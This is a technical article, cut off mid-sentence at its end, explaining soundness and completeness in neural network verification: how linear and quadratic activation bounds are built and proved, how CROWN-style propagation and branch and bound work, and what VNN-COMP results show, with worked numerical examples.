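# Sound and Unsound Activation Bounds in Neural Network Verification

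## What a verifier claims, and what soundness means

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field of computer science concerned with mathematical proofs about programs. A verifier tries to prove that a trained network has a given property at every input in a given region. Testing cannot prove this, because the region contains effectively infinitely many inputs, and a network that behaves well on a large sample may still fail on an untested input. Researchers have applied verifiers to image classifiers, controllers for physical systems, and ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results, which cover thirteen tools.

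Exact analysis of a large network is usually too slow, so most verifiers replace each part that is hard to analyze with two simpler functions, one meant to lie above the original and one meant to lie below it. If either function crosses the original, the verifier can report a false claim as proven.

### The problem and its three answers

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the verification problem as

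for all x in C, h(x) > 0.

C is the input region. The function h runs the network f on x and turns its outputs into one number, which is positive exactly when the network does what the user wants. Take an image classifier and a photograph x₀ whose correct class is c. The region C holds every image in which no pixel differs from the same pixel of x₀ by more than a small amount ε (mathematicians call this a ball in the ℓ∞ norm). The network gives each class i a score fᵢ(x), and h is the margin by which the correct class wins:

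h(x) = the smallest value of f_c(x) − fᵢ(x) over all other classes i.

If h is positive throughout C, no disturbance of size ε can change the label. Any x in C with h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample. Typical values of ε are small. One of the 2026 competition benchmarks uses 2/255 and 8/255, shifts of two and eight brightness levels out of 255.

A verifier can give three answers. "Verified" means that it claims a proof, "violated" that it has found a counterexample, and "unknown" that it has neither. Competition files ask whether a counterexample exists, so "unsat" corresponds to "verified" and "sat" to "violated".

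The difficulty sits in the neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs z of the previous layer, forms a weighted sum y = w·z + b, and passes y through an activation function σ. Common choices are ReLU, which is max(y, 0), and the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh. Weighted sums are easy to reason about over a whole region and activation functions are not. A verifier therefore first computes a pre-activation interval [l, u] containing every value y can take while x ranges over C. It then chooses a lower function L and an upper function U such that

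L(y) ≤ σ(y) ≤ U(y) for every y in [l, u].

These are the activation bounds. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this inequality to define upper and lower linear bounds, where L and U are straight lines. The inequality must hold for every input it covers. The verifier combines the bounds layer by layer (bound propagation) to compute a number that h cannot fall below. If that number is positive, the verifier answers "verified".

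### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never issues a false certificate, which means answering "verified" for a property that has a counterexample. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance and never answers "unknown".

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that prints "unknown" for every input is sound. Completeness is harder, and even a complete verifier is only guaranteed to reach an answer if it has unlimited time. On six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, the competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) explains that the underlying problem is NP-hard, so tool builders usually give up one of soundness, completeness and finishing in reasonable time. Early tools gave up finishing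 in reasonable time. Later ones mostly gave up completeness, on the view that a checker is of little use if it fails to prevent what it claims to prevent.

The literature agrees on the core of these definitions but differs on the details. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, require only that the property holds whenever a sound solver returns "holds". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires that every counterexample a sound verifier produces be genuine. The definitions disagree about a tool that computes an over-large set of possible outputs, finds that the set extends beyond the permitted outputs, and answers "violated" even though the network satisfies the property. Liu and colleagues would call that tool sound but incomplete, while the stricter definition makes it unsound.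 The definitions no longer conflict if the tool answers "unknown" in such cases, and from here on "violated" always means that the verifier has an actual counterexample. The developers of the verifier PyRAT, in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain completeness as a true or false result given enough time, which is the sense used here.

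The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are best avoided because papers differ on what counts as a positive. *FAME* (2026) equates soundness with having no false positives, where a positive is a certificate, while Meng and colleagues mean the same thing by having no false negatives, because their positive is an alarm.

### Why one error is worse than the other

A network with a single neuron shows the difference. The neuron computes ReLU(x) for inputs x from −2 to 2, so its largest value is 2, and the property h(x) = 2.1 − ReLU(x) > 0 holds with a margin of 0.1. The line 0.5x + 1 lies on or above ReLU over the whole interval and reaches 2 at the right-hand end, so the verifier can prove that h is at least 0.1, and it returns "verified". The looser line 0.5x + 1.2 also lies above ReLU but reaches 2.2. With it, the verifier can prove only that h is at least −0.1, so it returns "unknown"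 even though the property is true. The user can then try a tighter bound, or split the region and try again on each piece.

Now let the property be h(x) = 1.95 − ReLU(x) > 0, which is false at x = 2. Suppose the verifier uses the upper line 0.5y + 0.9. This line is unsound because its value at y = 2 is 1.9, below the true value of 2. The verifier then computes a lower bound of 0.05 on h and returns "verified". This false certificate looks the same as a valid one, so the user has no reason to try anything else.

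An unsound bound does not always lead to a wrong answer. With h(x) = 3 − ReLU(x), the same bad line gives the right answer because the property holds by a large enough margin to cover the error. A tool with unsound bounds can be right nearly all the time, which makes the problem hard to notice.

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for an incorrect answer. Guessing still gains points on average if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right. The real threshold is probably lower because, as Ladner and colleagues note, the true answer to an instance is generally not known. When tools disagree, the organisers require a valid counterexample from the tool that claims a violation. Outside the few benchmarks built with known answers, a false certificate that no competitor can refute earns the same points as a true one.

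A bound can be sound without being tight, meaning close to its function. Tighter bounds on individual neurons can even produce a looser bound on the network's output. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden sigmoid neurons whose pre-activation intervals are both [−2, 2]. They first bound the sigmoids by the tangent lines at the two ends of the interval, which lie quite far from the curve. The resulting winning margin is between 0.177 and 5.817, which proves the network robust because it is always positive. They then use a pair of parallel lines that lie much closer to the curve, and the margin is between −0.079 and 6.073, which doesn't prove robustness because it includes negative values.

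### Proved, refuted and unproved bounds

The upper line of that closely fitting pair illustrates a distinction that people often blur. It has the form 0.204y + k, and the question is which constants k make it a sound upper bound for the sigmoid on [−2, 2].

Calculus shows that the difference between the sigmoid and 0.204y reaches a maximum of about 0.52736 on the interval, near y = 0.917. The line 0.204y + k is therefore a sound upper bound for any k at or above that maximum. Since 0.528 is above it, 0.204y + 0.528 is proved sound without any testing.

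The constant that Zhang and colleagues print is 0.527. At y = 0.9 the printed line has the value 0.7106 and the sigmoid has the value 0.71095. One point is enough: the printed line is unsound. (The cause is presumably rounding to three decimals for the page, and the error is far too small to affect their example.)

Now suppose that somebody skips the calculus, evaluates the difference at a million random points, and takes the largest value found as k. The resulting line passes all million tests by construction. But the largest sampled value can't exceed the true maximum and will nearly always fall slightly below it, so the line is probably unsound by a minute amount. The bound is unproved because nobody has shown whether the line is sound, and it may still turn out to be.

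Soundness requires that the bound fail nowhere on the interval. If a million fresh test points, drawn uniformly at random from the interval, all pass, there is good statistical evidence (at the usual 95% level) that the bound fails on less than about three millionths of the interval. But if the failures occupy one ten-millionth of the interval, a million random tests will miss them about nine times in ten.

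On one fixed interval, such a failure may be harmless, since a very narrow crossing between a smooth curve and a straight line is also very shallow. But a verifier needs a rule that produces a bound for any [l, u], at thousands of neurons, for networks and regions its developers have never seen. Tests of that rule have to cover every combination of l, u and y, which leaves much more room to miss a failure, and the intervals that occur in practice may not resemble the ones tested. Samples can contribute to a proof only together with a guaranteed limit on how much the gap can change between one sample and the next.

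Whole verifiers can have the same problem. SobolBox, a competition entrant, treats the network as a black box. It evaluates the network at many well-spread points, improves the most extreme outputs with an optimiser, and returns "unsat" if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. That range may be smaller than the true range, but never larger. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The method is also unsound in the terms used here, so any particular "unsat" result is unproved, though it may well be correct.

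### A paper that reverses the words

*The Cost of Relaxation* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) calls convex relaxation "complete, but unsound", whereas nearly everyone else calls it sound but incomplete.

For a ReLU neuron with l < 0 < u, the relaxation replaces the exact function with three inequalities: the output is at least 0, at least y, and at most u(y − l)/(u − l). These describe a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU over the interval, along with many points that are not on it. Papamichail and colleagues call a set of constraints complete if it allows every input–output pair the network produces, and sound if it allows only those pairs. The triangle allows all the real pairs and others, so they call it "complete, but unsound".

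These labels would be harmless if they only described set inclusion, but the paper wrongly concludes that such an encoding leads a verifier to verify queries that are false of the network. That would follow if the query asked whether the network *can* reach some output, because extra pairs could then produce a false yes. But the paper's formal query requires *every* allowed output to satisfy the property, so extra pairs only add cases that have to pass. If the whole enlarged set passes, the network's own outputs pass too. The paper itself notes, when discussing robustness, that the exact encoding also certifies every neighbourhood that the relaxation certifies. The relaxation is therefore sound by the usual definition, which the paper's introduction gives for verification systems.

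So the "price of unsoundness" they measure is how loose the relaxation is. They bound the distance between the true outputs and those of a fully relaxed network, which can grow exponentially with depth, and they see such growth in 30 random networks. They also report a misclassification probability that approaches 1 once the input radius reaches 0.5. This probability is how often a linear model, made by replacing every ReLU with the upper edge of its triangle, picks a different class from the original network, not how often a verifier issues a false certificate.

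From here on, "sound" and "incomplete" have their usual meanings. A method is sound if it considers every real behaviour of the network, even if it also considers some impossible ones. It is incomplete if those impossible behaviours sometimes stop it from proving a true property.

### Where a guarantee can fail

A certificate is the end of a chain of steps, and one bad step is enough to spoil it.

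1. The inequality at a neuron. L and U must lie on the correct sides of σ at every point of [l, u]. The interval must also be right, since a bound that is sound on [−2, 2] promises nothing at 2.1.
2. The propagation. Multiplying by a negative weight turns an upper bound into a lower one, so the verifier has to choose between L and U according to sign at every connection. For linear bounds there is a short proof that the correct choice carries the guarantee through to the output.
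3. The final minimisation. The verifier ends up with a simple function that lies below h, and it needs a number no larger than that function's minimum over C. If the function is linear and C is a box, a formula gives the minimum exactly. If the function is curved, a numerical search may stop in the wrong valley and return a number that is too high.
4. The arithmetic. Proofs are about real numbers and computers round. The network that people deploy may also round differently from the one that the verifier analysed, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits that gap to mislead every sound verifier its authors know of.
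5. The code. In the 2023 competition the verifier Marabou reported success on 100% of a benchmark of vision transformers, and no participant could falsify a single instance. According to Zhou and colleagues, the claims later proved unsound because of problems in the way the tool used an external solver.

When a paper calls its method sound, the claim is usually that the inequalities, propagation and minimisation are mathematically correct. Readers tend to think the claim covers the software as well.

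### What soundness does not promise

If nothing in the chain fails, the verifier has proved that h is positive on C, but somebody still had to choose h and C.

Definitions of robustness differ in whether the network's label must be correct. Zhou and colleagues use a margin that refers to the correct class, while Zhang and colleagues define local robustness as requiring only that the label stay the same as at x₀. A network that classifies a dog as a car throughout the ball is robust under the second definition, and a sound verifier can certify it.

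No property of the verifier helps in choosing ε, the size of the region. Meng and colleagues point out that if ε is negligibly small, the result may not reflect the network's real robustness, and if ε is too large, the region includes images so different from the original that a different label would be reasonable.

The gap is clearest in language, because there is no obvious ball around a sentence. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP includes a network meant to recognise when a person is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each such question, turned them into vectors of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing those vectors as the region to verify. A certificate covers every point in the box, including points that no sentence would produce, but it does not cover a rewording the designers missed if its vector falls outside the box.

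## How sound linear bounds carry a guarantee to the output

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the method on which the winner of the 2026 competition and several of its competitors build. CROWN puts one straight line above each activation function and one below it. It then works backwards from the output to get a linear function of the input that never exceeds h. The minimum of a linear function is easy to find, and if this minimum is positive, the property holds.

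### Lines for ReLU

If the whole pre-activation interval [l, u] is at or above 0, ReLU(y) is simply y, and if the whole interval is at or below 0, ReLU(y) is 0. In both cases the function is already a straight line on the interval and serves as its own upper and lower bound. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u, which researchers call unstable, needs an approximation. CROWN's lines for it are

U(y) = u(y − l)/(u − l)

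L(y) = ay, for any a between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Between l and 0, ReLU(y) is 0, and U(y) is at least 0 because neither u nor y − l is negative. Between 0 and u, ReLU(y) is y, and a line of algebra gives

U(y) − y = −l(u − y)/(u − l).

This is at least 0 because l is negative and y is at most u. So the upper line is sound.

The lower line ay lies on or below ReLU for every real number y. If y is positive, ay is at most y because a is at most 1. If y is negative, ay is at most 0 because a is at least 0. Neither case depends on l or u. The upper line does depend on them, because it drops below ReLU when y is less than l or greater than u.

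### Tangents and chords for tanh and sigmoid

Tanh and sigmoid are convex (curving upwards) for negative y and concave (curving downwards) for positive y. A concave curve lies on or below all its tangents, and on or above the chord between any two of its points. The reverse is true of a convex curve. CROWN's rules follow from these facts.

| Interval | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | tangent at any point of the interval | chord joining the two ends |
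| u ≤ 0 | chord joining the two ends | tangent at any point of the interval |
| l < 0 < u | line from the left end that touches the curve at some d ≥ 0 | line from the right end that touches the curve at some d ≤ 0 |

The last row needs an argument because the curve changes from convex to concave inside the interval. The upper line is tangent to the curve on the positive side, where the curve is concave, so the line is on or above the curve for y ≥ 0. The line also meets the curve at y = l, so between l and 0 it is on or above the chord joining the curve's points at y = l and y = 0. The curve is convex there, so it is on or below that chord and therefore on or below the line. The mirrored argument shows that the lower line is on or below the curve.

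If the touching point d falls beyond u, CROWN uses the chord from l to u as the upper line. This is also sound, because the curve is still steeper than the chord at u and so must meet the chord from below.

For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the closely fitting upper line discussed earlier is the tangent from the left end. Verifiers find its tangent point d by numerical search. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) gives the range of usable tangent points as d to u, so overestimating d only loosens the line, while underestimating it makes the line unsound.

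### From the output back to the input

Suppose that the neurons of the last hidden layer have inputs y₁, y₂ and so on, and that

h = w₁σ(y₁) + w₂σ(y₂) + … + b.

The verifier needs a function that lies below h. If wᵢ is positive, multiplying Lᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ σ(yᵢ) by wᵢ keeps the inequality's direction, so wᵢLᵢ(yᵢ) lies below the term wᵢσ(yᵢ). If wᵢ is negative, multiplying σ(yᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(yᵢ) by wᵢ reverses the inequality, so wᵢUᵢ(yᵢ) lies below the term. The lower bound on the output therefore uses a neuron's lower line when its weight is positive and its upper line when its weight is negative. The upper bound uses the opposite line in each case. Adding up the bounds on the terms preserves the inequality.

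The result is linear in the yᵢ, and each yᵢ is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Let sᵢ be the slope of the line chosen for neuron i, and let Wᵢᵣ be the network's weight from neuron r of the previous layer to neuron i. After substitution, the output of neuron r carries the combined weight

vᵣ = w₁s₁W₁ᵣ + w₂s₂W₂ᵣ + …

and all the constants merge into a new b. What remains has the same form as before, a weighted sum of activation outputs plus a constant, but with one layer fewer. The verifier applies the same rule again, and repeats it until nothing but the input x remains. Each round produces a function that lies on or below the one before, so the last function lies on or below h everywhere in the region.

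This is CROWN's main theorem. From the second round on, an implementation has to choose the line by the sign of the combined weight vᵣ, not by the sign of any weight in the network itself.

### The minimum of the final line

The verifier now has a function v·x + k that lies on or below h. The region is usually a ball of radius ε around x₀ in an ℓp norm, meaning all x with ‖x − x₀‖p ≤ ε. The smallest value of the function on that ball is

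v·x₀ + k − ε‖v‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is called the dual of the norm with index p. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, which guarantees that v·δ is at least −‖v‖q‖δ‖p for any displacement δ, and some δ on the boundary of the ball attains equality. In the ℓ∞ case, the usual one for images, q is 1 and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The worst input sets every pixel to whichever end of its range lowers the function. In the ℓ1 case, q is ∞, and the worst input changes only the coordinate whose coefficient is largest in absolute value, moving it by the full radius of the ball.

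Since this is a formula, there is no search that could stop too early. The formula is also quick to evaluate. Zhang, Weng and colleagues report certifying networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, whereas the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. The formula does not apply to the variant with quadratic bounds that the CROWN paper also describes.

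### A network with three neurons

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the network

f = 4.9 − ReLU(1 + x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(1 + x₁) + 2 ReLU(1 + x₂).

The property is f > 0, so f plays the part of h. The first neuron's input, 1 + x₁ + x₂, has the interval [−1, 3], which makes it unstable. The other two have the interval [0, 2], so they are always active and the verifier can replace each of these ReLUs by its input. That leaves

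f = 4.9 − ReLU(1 + x₁ + x₂) − 2x₁ + 2x₂.

The remaining ReLU has a negative weight, so a lower bound on f needs its upper line. With l = −1 and u = 3 the line is 0.75(y + 1), which in terms of the inputs is 1.5 + 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂. Substituting gives

f ≥ 3.4 − 2.75x₁ + 1.25x₂.

The square of inputs is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin, so the minimum of the right-hand side is 3.4 − (2.75 + 1.25) = −0.6. Because this minimum is negative, the bound alone doesn't prove that f is positive, and the result is "unknown".

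The function reaches that minimum at (1, −1), so that point is worth trying as an input. The network's true output there is 4.9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = −0.1, so the point is a real counterexample. A tool that runs the network at the minimiser can therefore return "violated".

If the constant is 5.6 instead of 4.9, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.1, which proves that f is at least 0.1 on the whole square. The true minimum is 0.6. The difference of 0.5 is the gap between the line and ReLU at (1, −1), where the line equals 1.5 and ReLU equals 1. For a general constant c, the property is true whenever c is above 5, but this bound proves it only when c is above 5.5. For values in between, the verifier answers "unknown" to a true property because the bound is sound but not tight.

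A cruder method would bound each neuron separately and add up the worst cases. That gives c − 3 − 4 + 0, so it would need c above 7. This bound is loose because it combines worst cases that cannot occur together. The first ReLU equals 3 only if x₂ is 1, and the third equals 0 only if x₂ is −1. The verifier can account for such conflicts by carrying the lines back to the inputs.

The shape of the region also matters. On the disc of radius 1 around the origin, the dual norm of the vector (−2.75, 1.25) is its ordinary length, about 3.02, and the minimum with the original constant 4.9 is about 0.38. So the verifier can prove the property on the disc, even though the property fails on the square, where the counterexample lies in a corner outside the disc. The intervals computed for the square are still valid on the disc because the disc lies inside the square.

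If a programmer forgets the sign rule and uses the lower line with a = 0 for the first neuron, the supposed lower bound on the original network becomes 4.9 − 2x₁ + 2x₂. Its minimum is 0.9, so the verifier issues a false certificate.

### Every line depends on an interval

The three neurons take their values directly from the network's inputs, so their intervals were easy to work out. In a deeper network, a neuron's input depends on other neurons. CROWN treats that neuron as if it were the network's output and applies the theorem to it twice, once for the lower bound l and once for the upper bound u. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same procedure for the whole family of such methods.

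The proof is therefore an induction over layers. The first layer's intervals come directly from the input region, so the lines built on them are sound. Those lines make the second layer's intervals correct, and so on up to the output. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, the total work grows in proportion to m²n³, because the verifier goes back to the input once per layer.

If one interval is too narrow, the linear bounds computed from it may cross the activation function. The next layer's intervals then depend on an inequality that may be false, so no bound computed from them is guaranteed to hold.

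Suppose an error gives the first neuron in the small network the interval [−1, 0.5] instead of [−1, 3]. The same formula for the upper line now gives (y + 1)/3, which is sound on [−1, 0.5]. But at the input (1, −1), the neuron's true value is y = 1, where the line gives 0.67 and ReLU gives 1. With the constant 4.9, the verifier computes a minimum of about 0.23 and certifies a false property.

With the wrong interval [−1, 1], the upper line is 0.5(y + 1), which is also unsound on the real range. This time the computed minimum happens to be −0.1, the true minimum of f, so comparing the two minimums would not reveal the error. The function that produced the computed minimum is still wrong, because its value at (1, 1) is 2.9, while f is 1.9.

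Linear bounds stay sound when the interval is too wide. A line that is sound on [−2, 4] is also sound on [−1, 3], though looser than one fitted to [−1, 3]. So when the exact ends are hard to compute, a verifier can round them outwards.

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) add inequalities that each involve several neurons. They require each new inequality to follow from ones already established, so the same induction applies to these bounds.

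### Choosing the slope

CROWN's theorem holds for any slope a between 0 and 1 for the lower line of an unstable ReLU. The earlier method Fast-Lin, which handled only ReLU networks, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). CROWN sets a to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the function.

To measure the gain, Zhang, Weng and colleagues compared the two methods' certified radii. A certified radius is the largest ε for which a method can prove that no input in the ball changes the label to a chosen wrong one. Both methods are sound, so a larger radius reflects tighter bounds. On a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, CROWN's radii were 26% larger than Fast-Lin's in all three norms tested. On a four-layer network for handwritten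 digits, they were 19 to 21% larger. A caption in the paper's appendix mentions improvements of up to 28% on other networks. CROWN took up to about twice as long to run.

In the three-neuron network, the slope a affects the upper bound on f but not the lower bound, which uses only the upper line. The upper bound uses the first neuron's lower line, and with the constant 4.9 this means f is at most 8.9 − a. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 gives 8.15. CROWN's rule sets a = 1 and gives 7.9, which is the true maximum. A slope of 1.5 would give a false bound of 7.4, but the proof requires a to be between 0 and 1.

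Any slope in that range is allowed, so a program can search for the best one. In 2019, Lyu and colleagues did this by gradient descent, and also searched over tangent points for sigmoid and tanh. On a twelve-layer sigmoid network, their search certified a radius 93% larger than CROWN's. Xu and colleagues brought slope optimisation to branch-and-bound verification of ReLU networks. Their method is now known as α-CROWN, where α stands for all the slopes.

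The verifier runs two optimisations, and only the inner one must be exact for the bound to be sound. For fixed slopes, the inner optimisation minimises a linear function over the inputs. An unfinished search would return a number that is too high, so the verifier uses the dual-norm formula, which gives the exact minimum. The outer optimisation then maximises this result over the slopes. Every permitted choice of slopes gives a number at or below the true minimum of h, so the outer search can stop at any moment or get stuck and still return a valid lower bound, though it may not be the best one.

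*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the bounds are sound even if the search doesn't converge or the problem isn't convex. The program only has to keep each slope within [0, 1], so after each gradient step it moves any slope outside that range back to the nearest end. Optimising the slopes can still give a smaller radius than plain CROWN, as it did by 0.6% for Lyu and colleagues on one six-layer network, but that radius was still certified.

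A misprint in Xu and colleagues' formula for the lower bound illustrates the same point. The formula has a minimum over the slopes where they clearly mean a maximum. A verifier that followed it as printed would pick the loosest valid bound, so it would prove very little, but anything it did prove would still be true.

The freedom to choose slopes also applies to the intervals inside the network. Each end of each interval is a separate bound with its own proof, so the verifier can use different slopes for each, even for the two ends of the same interval. Giving every neuron its own slopes creates too many variables in a large network, so Wang and colleagues let neurons in the same layer share them. Optimising the intervals along with the output makes the problem non-convex, but it can give tighter bounds than a linear-programming solver working with fixed intervals.

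As the earlier sigmoid example showed, tighter lines can give a looser output bound. Lyu and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the verifier uses the same lines in every calculation and each tighter line is closer to the function at every point inside the interval. The two upper lines in the sigmoid example don't meet the second requirement, because they cross. The tangent at the right-hand end is closer to the curve near y = 2, even though the other line fits better over most of the interval.

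α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, follows this recipe. By its developers' account in Ladner and colleagues, it optimises the intermediate intervals and the final bound jointly by gradient ascent on graphics processors, and its library of sound linear bounds also covers functions such as trigonometric ones and max pooling. Vibecheck, which came second, uses the same kind of slope optimisation, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, shows the method almost bare. It first looks for a counterexample, then tries plain CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and answers "unknown" if neither bound is good enough. It finished ninth of thirteen.

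### What branch and bound adds

Even the best slopes aren't always enough. Wang and colleagues proved that, when the intervals are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the answer a linear-programming solver would find for the triangle relaxation, which applies all three sides of the triangle around each unstable ReLU at once. If that answer is negative, the verifier needs another method. Shmuel and Katz compute joint bounds for selected groups of neurons, and with this addition their verifier, Marabou, solved 49% more queries in their tests. The more common method is to split the problem.

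Changing the constant in the three-neuron network from 4.9 to 5.2 raises the true minimum to 0.2, so the property holds, but the linear bound gives −0.3. Adjusting the slope a can't improve this bound because a doesn't appear in it. The verifier therefore splits the square into the inputs where y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and those where y < 0. In the first branch the ReLU equals y, so f = 4.2 − 3x₁ + x₂, whose minimum over the square is 0.2. In the second branch the ReLU is 0, so f = 5.2 − 2x₁ + 2x₂, whose minimum over the square is 1.2. Both minima are positive, so the verifier returns "verified".

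In branch and bound, the verifier computes a lower bound on h for each branch, discards branches whose bound is positive, and splits the others again on another unstable neuron. The branches together cover the region, so if h is positive on each of them, it is positive on the whole region. The method is therefore sound if its bounds are sound, but a single false bound is enough to produce a false certificate.

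Completeness takes more care. The second branch contains only inputs with y < 0, but CROWN minimised over the whole square and found its minimum at (1, −1), which is outside the branch because y is 1 there. The result was sound, since the minimum over a larger set is never higher, but it was looser than necessary.

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, repairs this with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Throughout the second branch y is negative, so f + βy is at most f, and any lower bound on f + βy is also a lower bound on f. Written out, the new function is

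f + βy = (5.2 + β) − (2 − β)x₁ + (2 + β)x₂.

For β between 0 and 2, its minimum over the square is 1.2 + β. Setting β = 0 gives CROWN's earlier bound of 1.2, and β = 2 gives 3.2, the best possible bound for the branch. As with the slopes, every permitted value of β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can search for a good value by gradient ascent and stop at any point.

The multipliers also let the verifier detect branches that contain no inputs. Suppose that one split requires x₁ + x₂ to be at least 0.5 and another requires it to be negative. No input satisfies both, but plain CROWN doesn't detect the conflict and may still report a negative bound for the empty branch after every neuron has been split. The verifier then never reaches an answer, although it never gives a wrong one. With a multiplier β on each condition, the added terms −β(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) + β(x₁ + x₂) sum to 0.5β. This grows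 without limit as β grows, so the bound eventually becomes positive and the verifier discards the branch. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these multipliers is sound and complete for ReLU networks. Plain CROWN with the same splitting is sound but not complete, unless it uses a slower solver to detect the empty branches.

On 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a small convolutional network, CROWN alone verified 15.8%, while β-CROWN with branch and bound verified 72.7% in about seven seconds per image. Attacks found counterexamples for enough of the remaining images to show that no sound verifier could exceed 73.2%. β-CROWN with branch and bound works by computing a very large number of bounds, each of which takes little computation. On one benchmark of CIFAR-10 images, it averaged about 208,000 branches per property and timed out on 3% of properties, with a one-hour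 limit. A verifier that used a linear-programming solver for each branch averaged about 1,000 branches and timed out on 36%.

A user can stop the process early, because the smallest lower bound among the current branches is a sound lower bound on h at every stage. If that bound is not yet positive, the result is "unknown". For sigmoid and tanh, the process may never finish. Each piece of a split S-shaped curve is still curved, so splitting tightens the linear bounds but never makes them exact, whereas splitting a ReLU leaves two linear pieces that need no approximation.

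## Quadratic bounds: what has to be proved

Splitting a neuron closes the gap between a straight line and an activation function by shortening the interval. Another way to close it is to use a bound that bends. In the three-neuron network with the constant 4.9, the upper line for the first neuron on [−1, 3] was 0.75(y + 1). It gave −0.6 as a lower bound on f, whose true minimum is −0.1. Now replace the line with the parabola

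U(y) = (y + 1)²/4.

This is a sound upper bound for ReLU, because U(y) is never negative and U(y) − y = (y − 1)²/4 is never negative either. Since y = 1 + x₁ + x₂, the function below f becomes

4.9 − (2 + x₁ + x₂)²/4 − 2x₁ + 2x₂,

and its minimum over the square is −0.1, at the corner (1, −1). That is the exact answer. With the constant 5.2, the line gave −0.3 and the verifier had to split the square. The parabola gives 0.2, which proves the property without a split.

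Two steps that were easy for linear bounds need their own proofs for quadratic bounds. Because ReLU is convex, a line that is on or above ReLU at both ends of the interval is a sound upper bound, but a parabola that meets the same condition can still cross ReLU in between. The dual-norm formula also no longer applies, because it gives the minimum only for linear functions.

### A parabola below ReLU

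For a lower bound on an unstable neuron, take L(y) = ηy² + αy with η ≥ 0. This curve passes through the corner of ReLU at the origin. For negative y, ReLU is 0, so the bound needs ηy² + αy ≤ 0. Dividing by the negative number y turns this into ηy + α ≥ 0, which is hardest to satisfy at y = l. For positive y, ReLU is y, and dividing by y gives ηy + α ≤ 1, which is hardest to satisfy at y = u. So L is sound on [l, u] exactly when

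η|l| ≤ α ≤ 1 − ηu.

Setting η = 0 recovers CROWN's rule that the slope a must lie between 0 and 1. A line ay with such a slope never exceeds ReLU, but a parabola with η > 0 does when |y| is large enough. For example, y(y + 1)/2 is a sound lower bound on [−1, 1], but at y = 1.5 it equals 1.875, while ReLU equals 1.5. A pre-activation interval that is too narrow can therefore make the lower bound unsound as well as the upper one.

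In *BERN-NN-IBF*, Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues look for the parabola with the smallest area between itself and ReLU. They also allow a constant term, and require the parabola to be convex, at most 0 at y = l and y = 0, and at most u at y = u. These conditions are linear in the coefficients, so the search is a small linear program, and its solution is always 0, y, or y(y − l)/(u − l).

Their proof that the conditions are sufficient has a sign error in one case. For negative y and a positive linear coefficient, they drop a negative term and claim that the result is smaller, when it is larger. The proposition is still true because a convex function lies on or below its chords, and the chord from l to 0 is never positive.

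On [−1, 1], the best parabolic lower bound is y(y + 1)/2, which leaves an area of 1/6 between it and the ReLU. Every line ay with a slope between 0 and 1 leaves 1/2. On [−1, 3], the parabola y(y + 1)/4 leaves 7/6, while the line of slope 1 still leaves only 1/2. In general, on [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the parabola leaves an area of (l² + lu + u²)/6. This is smaller than the best line's area only when the farther endpoint is less than twice as far from zero as the nearer one.

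### An upper parabola that fails

Suppose a developer wants an upper parabola that starts flat at (l, 0) and ends at (u, u), so that it meets ReLU at both ends of the interval. Only one parabola does this:

U(y) = u(y − l)²/(u − l)².

On [−1, 1] it is (y + 1)²/4, the sound bound from the start of this section. On other intervals it may not be sound. It is never negative, so the part below zero causes no trouble. For positive y, the difference between the parabola and ReLU factorises as

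U(y) − y = u(y − u)(y − l²/u)/(u − l)².

The difference is negative between the two roots, l²/u and u. If u ≤ |l|, the root l²/u is at or beyond u, so the parabola does not fall below ReLU at any point in the interval. If u > |l|, the parabola lies below ReLU between l²/u and u.

On [−1, 3] the formula gives 3(y + 1)²/16. It is too low from y = 1/3 all the way to y = 3, which is two thirds of the interval, and at y = 5/3 it falls short of ReLU by 1/3. In the three-neuron network with the constant 4.9, the supposed lower bound on f is

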